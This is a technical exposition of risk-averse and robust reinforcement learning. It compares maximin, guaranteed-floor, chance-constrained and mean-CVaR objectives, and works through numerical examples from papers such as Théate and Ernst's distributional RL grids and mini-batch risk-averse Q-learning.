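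V(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) of the average of r + γV(s′),

where π(s) gives the probability of each action in state s, and P(s) ranges over the plausible transition probabilities from s. For a fixed policy, finding the worst model is itself an MDP, in which an opponent chooses probabilities instead of actions. The formula is correct for the same reason as the worst-case one, since a lower value in any state can only lower the total. If the set at each state includes every distribution over the possible next states, the two formulas coincide for an agent that does not randomize. If it includes the distributions that make no next state more than 1/α times as likely as stated, the result is nested CVaR.

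The set must also be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Otherwise the best policy may have to learn from experience. Grand-Clément gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past picks an action at random each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its guaranteed return is about 2.37. An agent that picks at random once, sees the result and then sticks to the better action is guaranteed about 4.29. If we make the set convex, it also includes a model in which both actions have a 50% chance of reaching the state with reward 1. Learning is useless in that model, so the guarantee falls back to about 2.37.

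Rectangularity is often a false assumption. In Petrik's pesticide example, the pests' unknown response is the same whatever state the field is in, but a rectangular set would allow a different response in each state. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows the harm this can do. Suppose a single unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In the first state, the best action has an expected return of 1 − p. In the second, the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or an action with an expected return of 2p − 1. An agent that is sure to start in the second state should choose the certain 0, because p might be 0, and the other action's expected return would then be −1.

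Now suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability. If it chooses at random between the two actions in the second state, its expected return is

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is. Taking the 0 every time guarantees nothing, since p might be 1. Randomizing is therefore better, because a value of p that hurts the agent in one state helps it in the other, much as a bet on red offsets a bet on black when the contents of an urn are unknown. A rectangular set would let p be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The hedge would then seem worthless, and the agent would take the certain 0.

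Without rectangularity, the best action in the second state depends on whether the agent might have started in the first, as in the example with bold and careful actions. There may then be no single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst-case expected return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The proof restates a classic problem, whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, as a question about the worst model. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees the backward method will work.

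Some sets of models are less pessimistic and still manageable. One allows the transition probabilities to depart from their estimates at most k times in a run, so the opponent cannot choose the worst model at every step. The agent adds the number of departures so far to the state, just as the static approach to CVaR adds the accumulated reward. This multiplies the number of states by k + 1, and it works only if the agent can tell when a departure has occurred.

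## How the worst return becomes a policy objective

A designer who wants to guard against bad returns still has to choose what the policy should maximize. Researchers have mainly used four objectives. With G for the return, they are:

- **Maximin.** Choose the policy with the highest minimum of G.
- **Guaranteed floor.** Among the policies whose return can never fall below a set floor, choose the one with the highest mean.
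- **Chance constraint.** Choose the highest mean among the policies with P(G ≤ R_min) ≤ ε, where R_min is the lowest acceptable return and ε is the highest acceptable probability of missing it.
- **Mean-tail sum.** Maximize α × E[G] + (1 − α) × T(G), where T is a tail measure such as VaR or CVaR.

Théate and Ernst start from an objective close to maximin, replace it with a chance constraint, and end with a weighted sum of the mean and a tail term. This section uses their notation, in which α is the weight on the mean and ρ is the share of probability in the tail.

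### One commute, four objectives

In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) describe a commuter who must get to work within 60 minutes. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes 21 minutes in light traffic, 31 in medium traffic and 71 in heavy traffic, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The station is 2 minutes away. With probability 0.9 the train leaves and reaches work 35 minutes later. Otherwise the commuter spends a minute finding out that the train is delayed, and can then either wait 4 minutes and try again or go home, which takes a minute.

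The table gives times in minutes for three plans that Bruyère and colleagues discuss and a fourth that follows from the same figures. Shorter times are better.

| Plan | Mean | Worst case | Chance of exceeding 60 | Average of the slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Car | 33 | 71 | 10% | 71 |
| Train, then bicycle after a third delay | 37.6 | 59 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Train, then car after a first delay | 37 | 75 | 1% | 40.8 |

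The bicycle is the best choice under maximin. If the commuter needs a guarantee of arriving within 60 minutes, the train with the bicycle in reserve has the best mean among the options that provide it. If a 1% chance of being late is acceptable, the train with the car in reserve is better, and if a 10% chance is acceptable, the car is best. The train with the car in reserve is also best under a sum that gives equal weight to the mean and the slowest 10%, but the car becomes the best choice when the weight on the mean exceeds about 88%.

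The train with the car in reserve has the longest worst case of the four plans, yet it does best under two objectives designed to avoid bad outcomes. It has a 1% chance of taking 75 minutes, but it avoids the long waits that cause the slowest trips under the other train plan.

Maximin can also make the average return considerably worse. If the trip must never take more than 45 minutes, the commuter can only cycle. With a limit of 49 minutes, the commuter can try the train once and fetch the bicycle if there is a delay. This policy takes 38.2 minutes on average, so accepting 4 more minutes in the worst case shortens the average trip by almost 7 minutes.

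### Guaranteeing a floor

Bruyère and colleagues call the search for such plans "beyond worst-case synthesis". The guarantee must hold whatever the environment does, and the probabilities affect only the mean. The commuter with the bicycle in reserve will therefore arrive on time even if the railway's punctuality figures are badly wrong. The guarantee fails only if something happens that the model leaves out, such as a puncture.

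To find the plan, a program first adds the elapsed time to each state. It then deletes every combination of place and time from which the commuter can't be sure of meeting the limit. This rules out the car, because 71 minutes is over the limit. It also rules out waiting after a third delay, because a fourth would leave the commuter at the station after 18 minutes, with a minute's journey home and 45 minutes of cycling still to go. Every remaining plan meets the limit, so the program chooses the one with the lowest mean time.

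Adding the mean makes the problem harder. If only the worst case matters, the best plan never revisits a place and depends only on the current one. A program can find it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a power of the input size. With the mean included, the commuter has to count delays. The running time of Bruyère and colleagues' algorithm grows with the limit itself rather than with the number of digits needed to write it, so measuring time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the number of states by about sixty.

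They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, by reducing a counting problem to it. The counting problem is to decide whether at least K subsets of a list of whole numbers have a sum of at most L. In their construction, the traveller's time so far equals the sum of a randomly chosen subset. The traveller then chooses between an exit with a low mean time, which breaks the limit if the sum is above L, and a slower exit that is always safe. The mean time of the best plan therefore shows how many subsets have a sum of at most L.

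The results are better when the process never ends and the goal is a high average reward per step. With no deadline, the policy can follow the plan with the best mean for K steps and, if the total is too low, follow a worst-case plan for L steps to make up the loss. As K grows, the chance of needing to recover falls exponentially, while L has to grow only polynomially. The policy can therefore come as close as desired to the best mean in the parts of the process where a guarantee is possible. Adding the mean also leaves the problem in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone.

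A guaranteed floor improves on maximin because it uses all the returns above the floor. But like maximin, it doesn't account for how improbable a bad outcome is.

### Limiting the probability of a bad return

The chance constraint removes that fault and is older than reinforcement learning. In *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), the economist Lester Telser proposed a "safety-first" rule that maximizes expected income while keeping the probability of falling below a disaster level within a set limit. Théate and Ernst's constraint has the same form, though they do not cite Telser.

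The rule is easy to apply to a single choice with normally distributed returns. At a 10% limit, it requires the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations to be at least the floor. Suppose an investor can mix a safe asset that returns 2% with a risky one that has a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and accepts a 10% chance of losing more than 5%. A share x in the risky asset is acceptable if 2 + 6x − 1.28 × 15x ≥ −5, so the investor can put up to about 53% into it, for an expected return of about 5.2%.

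In an MDP the calculation is much harder, because the best action depends on what has already happened. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

If the first cost is 1, the certain cost brings the total to 4, which is within the budget. If the first cost is 3, the certain cost brings the total to 6, which exceeds the budget, so only the gamble can keep the total within it. An agent that remembers the first cost stays within the budget with probability 75%, compared with 50% for an agent that always takes the same action.

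The objective also has an awkward effect in this example. After bad luck, the agent takes the gamble, which is the more expensive action at an average cost of 3.5, to keep a chance of meeting the target. The constraint does not penalize the agent for going further over budget.

Haase and Kiefer study how hard it is to decide whether any policy can stay within a budget with a given probability. A program can track the money spent, but the number of states then grows with the size of the budget, as it does for the commuter's limit. They prove that for MDPs without loops the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a single budget limit. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and researchers generally believe that the hardest of these take more than polynomial time.

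For MDPs with loops and several limits combined, the worst cases provably take exponential time. The proof leaves open whether a single limit is as hard when there are loops. Finding the best mean under a chance constraint is at least as hard as deciding whether any policy meets the constraint, because the first problem includes the second.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, separate this difficulty from that of learning the transition probabilities. Their method tracks the remaining budget and works backwards from the end to calculate the probability of exceeding it. It rounds each cost up and the budget down, so rounding can only make a policy look less safe than it is. At every step it also uses the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given the data.

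Because the same data can be used to evaluate every policy, an agent needs few samples. The number needed to learn rewards to a given accuracy depends on that accuracy and the discount factor in the same way as in an ordinary MDP. Certifying safety adds a term that scales with the inverse square of the safety margin. But Lu and Yi assume a solver that can find the best certified policy, without claiming that it runs in polynomial time, and more data won't make that planning problem easier.

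### From a constraint to a weighted sum

Théate and Ernst start with the aim of maximizing the expected return while avoiding low worst-case returns. They reach a usable algorithm in three steps, each of which changes the objective.

The first step replaces "avoid low worst-case returns" with P(G ≤ R_min) ≤ ε. If ε were zero, this would guarantee returns above R_min. With ε above zero, the policy's worst return can be arbitrarily low, as long as returns at or below R_min are rare enough. Like error-state risk, the constraint ignores severity.

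The second step replaces the constraint with a utility function,

U = α × E[G] + (1 − α) × T(G),

where T is VaR or CVaR for a tail of size ρ. The change of measure would not lose much by itself. For continuous returns, the chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR at level ε is at least R_min. Requiring the CVaR to be at least R_min would be stricter, because CVaR is never higher than VaR. But U does not require either of them to reach any particular level. It contains neither R_min nor ε, and although someone could set ρ equal to ε, nothing in the formula takes the place of R_min. A weight of α = 0.5 means that one unit of mean return always makes up for one unit in the tail, whether the tail is comfortably above the acceptable minimum or far below it.

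With a limited set of policies, adjusting α may not recover the constraint, although penalties can often replace constraints. Suppose one plan has a mean of 20 and a tail score of 0, a second has 12 and 4, and a third has 10 and 10. If the tail score must be at least 3, the second plan is best. Its utility is 4 + 8α, compared with 20α for the first plan and 10 for the third. It beats the first only if α is below one third and the third only if α is above three quarters, so no value of α selects it.

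In the third step, the agent recalculates U in each state for the return from that state onwards and picks the action with the highest value, rather than choosing a whole policy with the highest U at the start. This makes the method easy to add to existing distributional reinforcement learning programs. They already learn the whole distribution of returns for each action, so only the rule for picking actions has to change. However, the agent ignores the rewards it has already received, so its policy may not have the highest U for the run as a whole.

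Théate and Ernst acknowledge that maximizing U is "not exactly equivalent" to their constrained objective, but they call it a relevant step towards that objective. They also say they did not study whether the algorithm converges. They suggest that future work could discard actions that carry too much risk, which would restore something like the constraint.

### The "risky rewards" grid

One test problem is simple enough to solve by hand. An agent on a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals in three moves. The first two moves each have a mean reward of −0.1. The third has a mean reward of 0.3 at the safe goal. At the risky goal, its mean reward is 1.0 with probability 0.75 and −1.0 with probability 0.25. Every reward has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

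The totals below leave out discounting. The safe goal has a mean of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the risky goal has a mean of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The noise over three moves has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.173. The 10% VaR of the safe goal is 0.1 − 1.28 × 0.173, or about −0.12. For the risky goal, runs with the bad reward average −1.2, and the worst 40% of them make up the worst 10% of all runs. The 40% quantile of a normal distribution is 0.25 standard deviations below its mean, so the VaR is −1.2 − 0.25 × 0.173, or about −1.24.

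The safe goal has the higher utility when

0.1α − 0.12(1 − α) > 0.3α − 1.24(1 − α),

which holds for α below about 0.85. Including the discount factor of 0.9 hardly changes this figure. Théate and Ernst set α to 0.5, where the utilities are about −0.01 for the safe goal and −0.47 for the risky one. Any α between 0 and 0.84 leads to the same choice, so the test shows that the agent can avoid an obvious risk but says little about how precisely α controls its caution.

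The grid also shows how U can disagree with the constraint in both directions. If returns of −0.5 or less may occur in at most 10% of runs, the risky goal is unacceptable because it leads to such returns in about 25% of runs, but an agent with α = 0.9 would still choose it. If the lowest acceptable return is −2 instead, both goals easily meet the constraint and the risky one has the better mean, but an agent with α = 0.5 would choose the safe goal.

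The noise in Théate and Ernst's test problem is normally distributed and has no lower limit, so the worst-case return is minus infinity for every policy. Maximin therefore can't rank the policies, and no policy can guarantee a minimum return. Their program represents returns only between −2 and 2, but that lower limit is a setting of the software and doesn't measure a policy's risk. In this problem, "the worst returns achievable by a policy" has to mean the lower tail of its returns.

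The choice of tail measure also affects which goal the agent prefers. Théate and Ernst use VaR in their experiments because it is popular and easy to read from a learned distribution. Suppose the risky goal instead gives a reward of 1.0 on average with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Its mean total is 0.25, still higher than the safe goal's. Its 10% VaR is about 0.52, because the disaster accounts for only the worst 5% of runs and the 10% cutoff falls among the good runs. The risky goal has both the better mean and the better VaR, so an agent using VaR prefers it at every α, even at α = 0, which Théate and Ernst describe as fully risk-averse.

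CVaR includes the disaster, so the worst 10% of runs average about −4.9 at the risky goal, compared with −0.20 at the safe goal. The safe goal has the higher utility for α below about 0.97. VaR is consistent with the chance constraint, which allows a disaster with 5% probability when ε is 10%. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable therefore objects to the constraint as well as to VaR.

### Choosing by the tail in every state

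The agent makes only one real choice in the grid, so the example can't show the problem with recalculating U in each state. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, examine the same procedure with CVaR alone, which corresponds to α = 0. Their proof gives one example in which the procedure fails to optimize static CVaR, measured once on the whole run, and another in which it fails to optimize nested CVaR, measured again at every step. The numbers below fit their conditions, with a tail of 30%.

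In the example about static CVaR, a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 1 and stops, or receives nothing and then chooses between a certain 0.01 and a second fair toss that pays 1 or 0. Taken alone, the second toss has a CVaR of 0, because it pays nothing half the time and CVaR averages only the worst 30% of outcomes. The agent therefore takes the certain 0.01, which gives the whole run a CVaR of 0.01.

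If the agent tossed again, only a quarter of runs would end with nothing. The worst 30% of runs would then consist of the 25% that return 0 and another 5% that return 1, for a CVaR of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The better policy is simple, since it always tosses in that state. The agent misses it because it ignores the earlier 50% chance of receiving 1.

In the nested CVaR example, the agent chooses at the start between a certain 0.01 and a two-stage gamble. The first toss leads either to a certain 1 or to a second toss for 1 or 0. The gamble pays 0 with probability 25% and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.17 and an agent using CVaR accepts it. An agent using nested CVaR values the second toss at 0, and therefore the first toss at 0 too, so it chooses the certain 0.01.

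The procedure thus measures all the remaining randomness at once, as static CVaR would, but ignores what has already happened, as nested CVaR would.

Giving the mean some weight does not remove the fault. In the first example, let the certain payment be 0.26 and let α be 0.5. At the choice, the second toss has a mean of 0.5 and a CVaR of 0, so its utility is 0.25 and the agent takes the 0.26. Over the whole run, however, tossing again has the higher utility, 0.458 compared with 0.445 for taking the payment. If VaR replaces CVaR, the agent makes the same choice but loses much more, because tossing again would have a utility of 0.875 over the whole run.

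Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* how much return this fault can lose with only two decisions. At each decision, the agent either loses 5 for certain or takes a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. CVaR is calculated over the worst 10% of outcomes. The gamble alone has a CVaR of −10, so the agent accepts the loss of 5 at the second decision. At the first decision, the gamble followed by that loss has a CVaR of −15, while two certain losses give −10. The agent therefore never gambles and always ends with a return of −10.

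If it gambled both times, it would lose 20 in 1% of runs and finish with 90 or 200 in the others. The worst 10% of runs would average (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.10 = 79. (The paper's table lists 7.9, but the definition gives 79.) Someone who wanted good results in the worst tenth of runs would prefer 79 to −10.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, within a broad family of measures that reweight outcomes by rank, the procedure has a general guarantee only for the mean or a rescaled version of it. The family includes CVaR but not the minimum, whose weights change abruptly. The minimum can be optimized state by state.

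### Repairs

The fixes for static CVaR give the agent some record of the past. Lim and Malik use the threshold described earlier, which starts at s, the VaR of the whole run. After each reward r, the agent replaces s with (s − r)/γ and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below the new threshold. In their first example, the best policy starts with a threshold of 1. After an initial reward of 0, the threshold is still 1, so the certain 0.01 has a shortfall of 0.99 and the second toss has an average shortfall of 0.5. The agent correctly tosses again.

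The program remains simple because it learns only one return distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold. This is enough when there is a single best policy that depends only on the current state. In other problems, the best later actions can vary with the threshold, and so can the distribution. Even when such a policy exists, Lim and Malik prove only that, under an additional condition, further learning would leave the correct distributions unchanged. They do not show whether learning reaches those distributions from any starting point.

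Zhou and colleagues instead make the learned distribution depend on the entire history of states and actions. The agent adds the rewards already received to those still to come and applies the risk measure to the total. They prove that the method converges to the best policy for every measure in their family, though their analysis mainly covers problems where the current state and action determine the next state. The method is difficult to use in practice because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

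Bäuerle and Ott's method of tracking a running total is enough for CVaR. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two reasons why it works poorly for programs that learn from experience. First, the agent gets no reward until the end of the run, so it struggles to learn which action helped. Second, with no rewards along the way, the backward equation only requires each value to equal γ times the average of later values. If the values are bounded, as they usually are in a learning program, the only solution is zero everywhere.

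Muni and colleagues solve both problems by crediting the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. If the agent still needs 1 to reach its threshold and receives 0.4, the shortfall falls to 0.6 and the agent gets a credit of 0.4. Reward beyond the threshold adds no credit. The credits add up to the total reduction in shortfall over the run, so the best policy stays the same, but the backward equation now has only one bounded solution, the correct one, and repeated calculation converges to it. A program still has to round the running total to a grid, and Muni and colleagues bound the resulting error. One calculation covers every starting threshold, and so every tail size.

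They also describe two other methods from 2026. Kim and Min's method learns a tail value and a tail probability, but works only for runs of fixed maximum length. The method by Bäuerle and colleagues learns whole return distributions, but still delays the reward until the end of the run.

These methods optimize CVaR alone, so they ignore returns above the tail. The closest fix for Théate and Ernst's utility is in *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025). It considers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs with different tail sizes. Since the mean is the CVaR of a 100% tail, a weighted sum of the mean and a 10% CVaR belongs to this family. The version of U in Théate and Ernst's experiments does not, because it uses VaR.

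The method replaces the risk measure with an ordinary average of a transformed return. For a mean-CVaR sum with threshold q, a total return of z receives the score

αz + (1 − α) × [q − (1/ρ) × (shortfall of z below q)].

With equal weights and a 10% tail, each unit of return below q counts for 5.5 and each unit above counts for 0.5. An agent that tracks its accumulated reward and the current discount can maximize the average score by working backwards. The program then resets q to the VaR of the resulting policy and repeats.

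Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but the program may still miss the best policy, as the example with the certain payment of 0.26 shows. If the program starts with the policy that takes the payment, q is 0.26. At the choice, the payment then scores 0.26 and the second toss averages 0.16, so the program keeps the payment and stops. If it starts with the policy that tosses again, q is 1. The payment then scores −0.60 and the toss −0.08, so the program keeps the toss, which is the better policy for the whole run. For a sum of the mean and one CVaR, a simple remedy is to try many values of q and keep the best result. With many tail sizes, a full search over all the thresholds soon becomes impractical.

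A second paper by Moghimi and Ku, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), extends the method to programs that learn an explicit policy alongside the return distribution, and to programs that learn from a fixed set of past data. Learning from past data is useful where experimenting is dangerous, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to incur some of the bad returns it is supposed to avoid. The paper's convergence proof covers only learning by interaction, with finitely many states and actions.

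## Simulation experiments with worst-case and tail objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the rewards and the states that follow, and gradually chooses actions that lead to higher returns more often. It usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate an action's risk from its own experience.

Researchers mostly test risk-averse programs in simulations, where mistakes do little harm. Early programs stored the worst result of each action. Later ones learn the whole return distribution and use its lower tail, so one unlucky result affects them less.

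### Remembering the worst result

Q-learning, a standard method since 1989, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, as an estimate of the expected return. After every step it moves this number part of the way towards the latest result:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × [r + γV(s′)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the highest Q among the actions available there. The learning rate η sets how far one result moves the estimate.

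Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous criterion and proposed a worst-case counterpart to Q-learning. Heger counted costs and kept the highest. With rewards, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γV(s′) }.

The agent keeps its old estimate unless the latest result is worse. This rule applies the worst-case formula for backward induction to the next states the agent has seen, rather than to a list of possible ones.

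Suppose an action ends the run and gives a reward of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −100 in the remaining case. Both estimates start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Moment | Q-learning | Heger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first bad result | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it | −9.1 | −100 |
| 20 good results later | −0.23 | −100 |
| 50 good results later | 0.95 | −100 |

Under Q-learning, each good result removes a tenth of the remaining error. Heger's rule instead keeps the smaller of the old estimate and the new one, so an estimate of −100 stays at −100 however often the agent later receives 1. The low estimate also reduces the value of any earlier action that leads to this state, if the state offers nothing better.

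An estimate of −100 is correct if the aim is to estimate the literal worst-case return. But the rule would respond the same way to a faulty sensor reading and could never correct the mistake. It also gives no protection before the bad result first occurs, because until then the agent treats the action as perfectly safe. The agent has about a 10% chance of seeing the bad result in 100 tries and a 63% chance in 1,000.

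Later researchers, including Gaskett in 2003, found the worst-case approach too pessimistic for most uses. *Learning to avoid risky actions* (Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) describes a milder method by Neuneier and Mihatsch. It multiplies the difference between the latest result and the current estimate by 1 − k if the result was better than expected and by 1 + k if it was worse. Setting k to zero gives ordinary Q-learning.

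With a small learning rate, the estimate settles where the weighted good and bad surprises balance. For a single decision, this is an expectile that weights shortfalls by (1 + k)/2 and excesses by (1 − k)/2. In the example, the mean is about 0.9, and the estimate is about −0.9 at k = 0.9 and −16 at k = 0.99. It approaches −100 only as k approaches 1, so for any smaller k it still depends on the probability of the disaster.

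### An agent with adjustable fear

Malfaz and Salichs wanted an agent that would avoid actions that usually turn out well but occasionally do great harm. Their agent, whose design they based on the emotion of fear, stores two numbers for each action: the ordinary average Q and a worst value, Q_worst, which it updates much as Heger's rule does. It then picks the action with the highest

Q_fear = β × Q + (1 − β) × Q_worst.

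The "daring factor" β lies between 0 and 1. The formula applies only if Q_worst is at or below a set limit; otherwise Q_fear equals Q. Because the agent stores Q and Q_worst separately, β can change at any time without retraining. Neuneier and Mihatsch's agent would have to relearn its estimates for each value of k.

Malfaz and Salichs tested the agent in a text-based role-playing game, where it becomes hungry, thirsty and weak. Its reward is the change in its wellbeing, which falls as these needs grow. Food, water and medicine each satisfy one need. An elixir satisfies all three with probability 95%, but otherwise it poisons the agent and raises each need by 4, for a reward of −12. The agent learned for 45,000 steps, then ran for another 30,000 while Malfaz and Salichs lowered its daring factor in stages.

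At β = 1, the agent drank the elixir when hungry or thirsty and was sometimes poisoned. At β = 0.8, it still drank the elixir 21 times, probably when thirsty, because its estimates for water and elixir were very close in that state. At low values of β, it stopped drinking the elixir and was no longer poisoned. It also stopped fetching the elixir, because the low worst-case value of drinking it had spread to the actions that lead to drinking it.

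This was a single trial in a game where the agent could not die. After several preliminary experiments, Malfaz and Salichs set the limit at −12, exactly the reward for being poisoned. A designer who doesn't know how bad the rare outcome is could not choose the limit so precisely. At β = 0.5, an action with an average of 8.9 scores 8.9 if its worst value is −11.9, but −1.55 if its worst value is −12.

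The probability of the bad outcome also barely affects the formula's results. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10, or −12 with some small probability, and a safe action always gives 5. If the probability of −12 is 5%, the agent picks the risky action when β is above about 0.81. If the probability is one in a million, the threshold is still about 0.77, provided the agent has seen the bad outcome once.

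### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos popularized in 2017, replaces the single number Q(s, a) with an estimate of the whole return distribution, Z(s, a). The program takes the estimated distribution for the next state and action, multiplies every return in it by γ, and adds the reward just received. It then moves the distribution for the current action a little towards the result. Over many steps, outcomes accumulate in proportion to how often they occur. In symbols, Z(s, a) should have the same distribution as

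R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′),

where R is the random reward, s′ the random next state, and a′ the action the policy takes there.

Unlike under Heger's rule, a single disaster then no longer fixes the estimate permanently. In the earlier example, a program that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result would give the return of −100 a probability of 10% just after the disaster, and about 1.2% after 20 good results. The estimate would keep falling towards the true frequency and jump whenever another disaster occurred. The program would still treat a return of −100 as possible, but rare.

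A designer has to choose how to represent the distribution of returns and how to measure the distance between two distributions. Théate and Ernst used a neural network that gives the probability of a return at or below any value. The network's structure ensures that this probability never falls as the value rises, as a valid distribution requires. Training reduces the squared differences between the predicted and target probabilities.

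The program then reads the mean and the 10% VaR from the curve and picks the action with the highest utility, which here weights the two equally. This utility has the same form as Q_fear, with a quantile in place of the worst experience. The program uses it to choose actions during training and to select the assumed next action when updating the distribution.

### Théate and Ernst's three grids

Théate and Ernst compared this program with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that optimizes only the expected return. They built three test problems on three-by-three grids in which the route with the highest expected return differs from the cautious route.

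| Grid | Program | Mean | 10% VaR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | Risk-neutral | 0.300 | −1.246 | −0.474 |
| Risky rewards | Risk-sensitive | 0.100 | −0.126 | −0.013 |
| Risky transitions | Risk-neutral | 0.703 | 0.118 | 0.411 |
| Risky transitions | Risk-sensitive | 0.625 | 0.346 | 0.485 |
| Risky grid world | Risk-neutral | 0.347 | −1.030 | −0.342 |
| Risky grid world | Risk-sensitive | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.175 |

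On "risky rewards", the results agree with the earlier calculation by hand.

On "risky transitions", reaching either of two goals gives an average reward of 1.0, and every move that does not reach a goal gives a reward of −0.3. After each move, wind pushes the agent one square left with probability 50%. The nearer goal is one move away against the wind, so each attempt succeeds half the time. The agent needs two moves on average, for a mean return of 0.7. It needs four or more in one run out of eight, which explains the VaR of about 0.1.

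The cautious agent heads for the farther goal, where the wind helps it. The reported mean is consistent with a route that takes two moves in three quarters of runs and three in the rest. Its mean return is 0.078 lower, but it avoids spending many moves against the wind.

On "risky grid world", a trap lies directly between the start and the goal. Entering it costs 0.2 with probability 75% and 2.0 otherwise, while the goal pays 1.0 and every other move costs 0.2. The wind blows to the left with probability 25%. The risk-neutral program takes the direct route, and the cautious one goes around the trap on the left, where the wind cannot push it into the trap. The detour costs only 0.014 in mean return and raises the VaR by more than 1. (The paper's appendix marks the trap as the end of a run, but the reported results fit a run that continues to the goal.)

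Based on the reported figures, the cautious route has the higher utility on "risky transitions" only if the weight on the mean is below about 75%. On "risky grid world", it has the higher utility up to a weight of about 99%. An even weighting therefore favors the cautious route on both grids, but a weight of 80% would favor the short route on "risky transitions" and the cautious route on "risky grid world".

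Théate and Ernst conclude that their program significantly outperforms DQN on the utility. The comparison favors their program because it maximizes the utility and DQN doesn't. The separate figures for the mean and VaR are more informative because they show what the agent gave up and gained. A comparison with another risk-sensitive program would have been a harder test.

The experiments show that the program can find a cautious policy in problems simple enough to solve by hand. Théate and Ernst designed the problems and the scoring around the assumption that the worst returns are the right measure of risk, so the experiments do not test that assumption. Théate and Ernst offer no convergence theory and call for tests in more complex environments.

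### Taking the worst of a small batch

A learning program has difficulty applying CVaR to the next state, because one observed transition gives little information about the tail. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, avoid this difficulty by using the rule described earlier, which averages the worst result among N random draws of the next state. The worst result in each batch of N draws is an unbiased estimate of this average, so the program can learn it the same way it learns an ordinary mean.

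Patel and Ruszczyński prove that the measure is coherent and becomes more cautious as N grows. It equals the mean when N = 1, and the mean minus half the average absolute difference between two independent draws when N = 2. It approaches the worst case as N goes to infinity. The table shows the measure for a single use of the protected and unprotected plans.

| Batch size N | Protected plan | Unprotected plan |
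|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 26 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 7.6 | −51.2 |
| 100 | −62.4 | −100.0 |
| 1,000 | −110.0 | −100.0 |

Protection scores higher for every batch size from 2 to 255. Larger batches are so likely to include the protected plan's more severe 1% disaster that protection scores lower, as it does under the literal worst case.

The measure gives gradually less weight to better returns, whereas CVaR ignores all returns above a cutoff. If we rank returns from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a return at rank u has weight N(1 − u)^(N−1). For N = 2, the weight falls linearly from 2 to 0, so good returns still count a little. Patel and Ruszczyński show that the measure is equivalent to averaging CVaRs over tails of every size.

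Patel and Ruszczyński tested the risk measure on a simulated underwater robot that collects data at some points and transmits it at others. The penalty for moving is larger when the robot carries more data, and the robot may be destroyed at any step. A network that controlled every move failed to learn a workable policy, so they used a shortest-path program to plan the route. The learned policy decides only whether to head for the nearest collection point or the nearest transmission point.

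Training used 8,000 runs on seven-by-seven grids. The main test used 300 new ten-by-ten grids, with a 0%, 5% or 10% chance of destruction at each step. The risk score, for which lower is better, is the upper semideviation. This is the average amount by which a run's loss exceeds the mean loss, counting zero for runs with a loss below the mean.

| Chance of destruction per step | Mean reward, N = 1 | Mean reward, N = 2 | Semideviation, N = 1 | Semideviation, N = 2 |
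|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229.3 | 220.0 | 742.4 | 719.1 |
| 5% | 127.2 | 129.4 | 211.1 | 186.2 |
| 10% | 38.0 | 51.7 | 122.3 | 111.7 |

With no chance of destruction, caution reduced the mean by 4% and the semideviation by 3%. At a 10% chance of destruction, the cautious robot did better on both, with a mean 36% higher. This is probably because, as an example run shows, the cautious robot delivers its data sooner instead of carrying a large load over a long distance.

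Patel and Ruszczyński attribute the higher mean to the link, described earlier, between coherent measures and altered probabilities. A policy that optimizes such a measure should hold up better when the simulator is wrong. During training, they reduced the weight of later rewards with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of simulating destruction.

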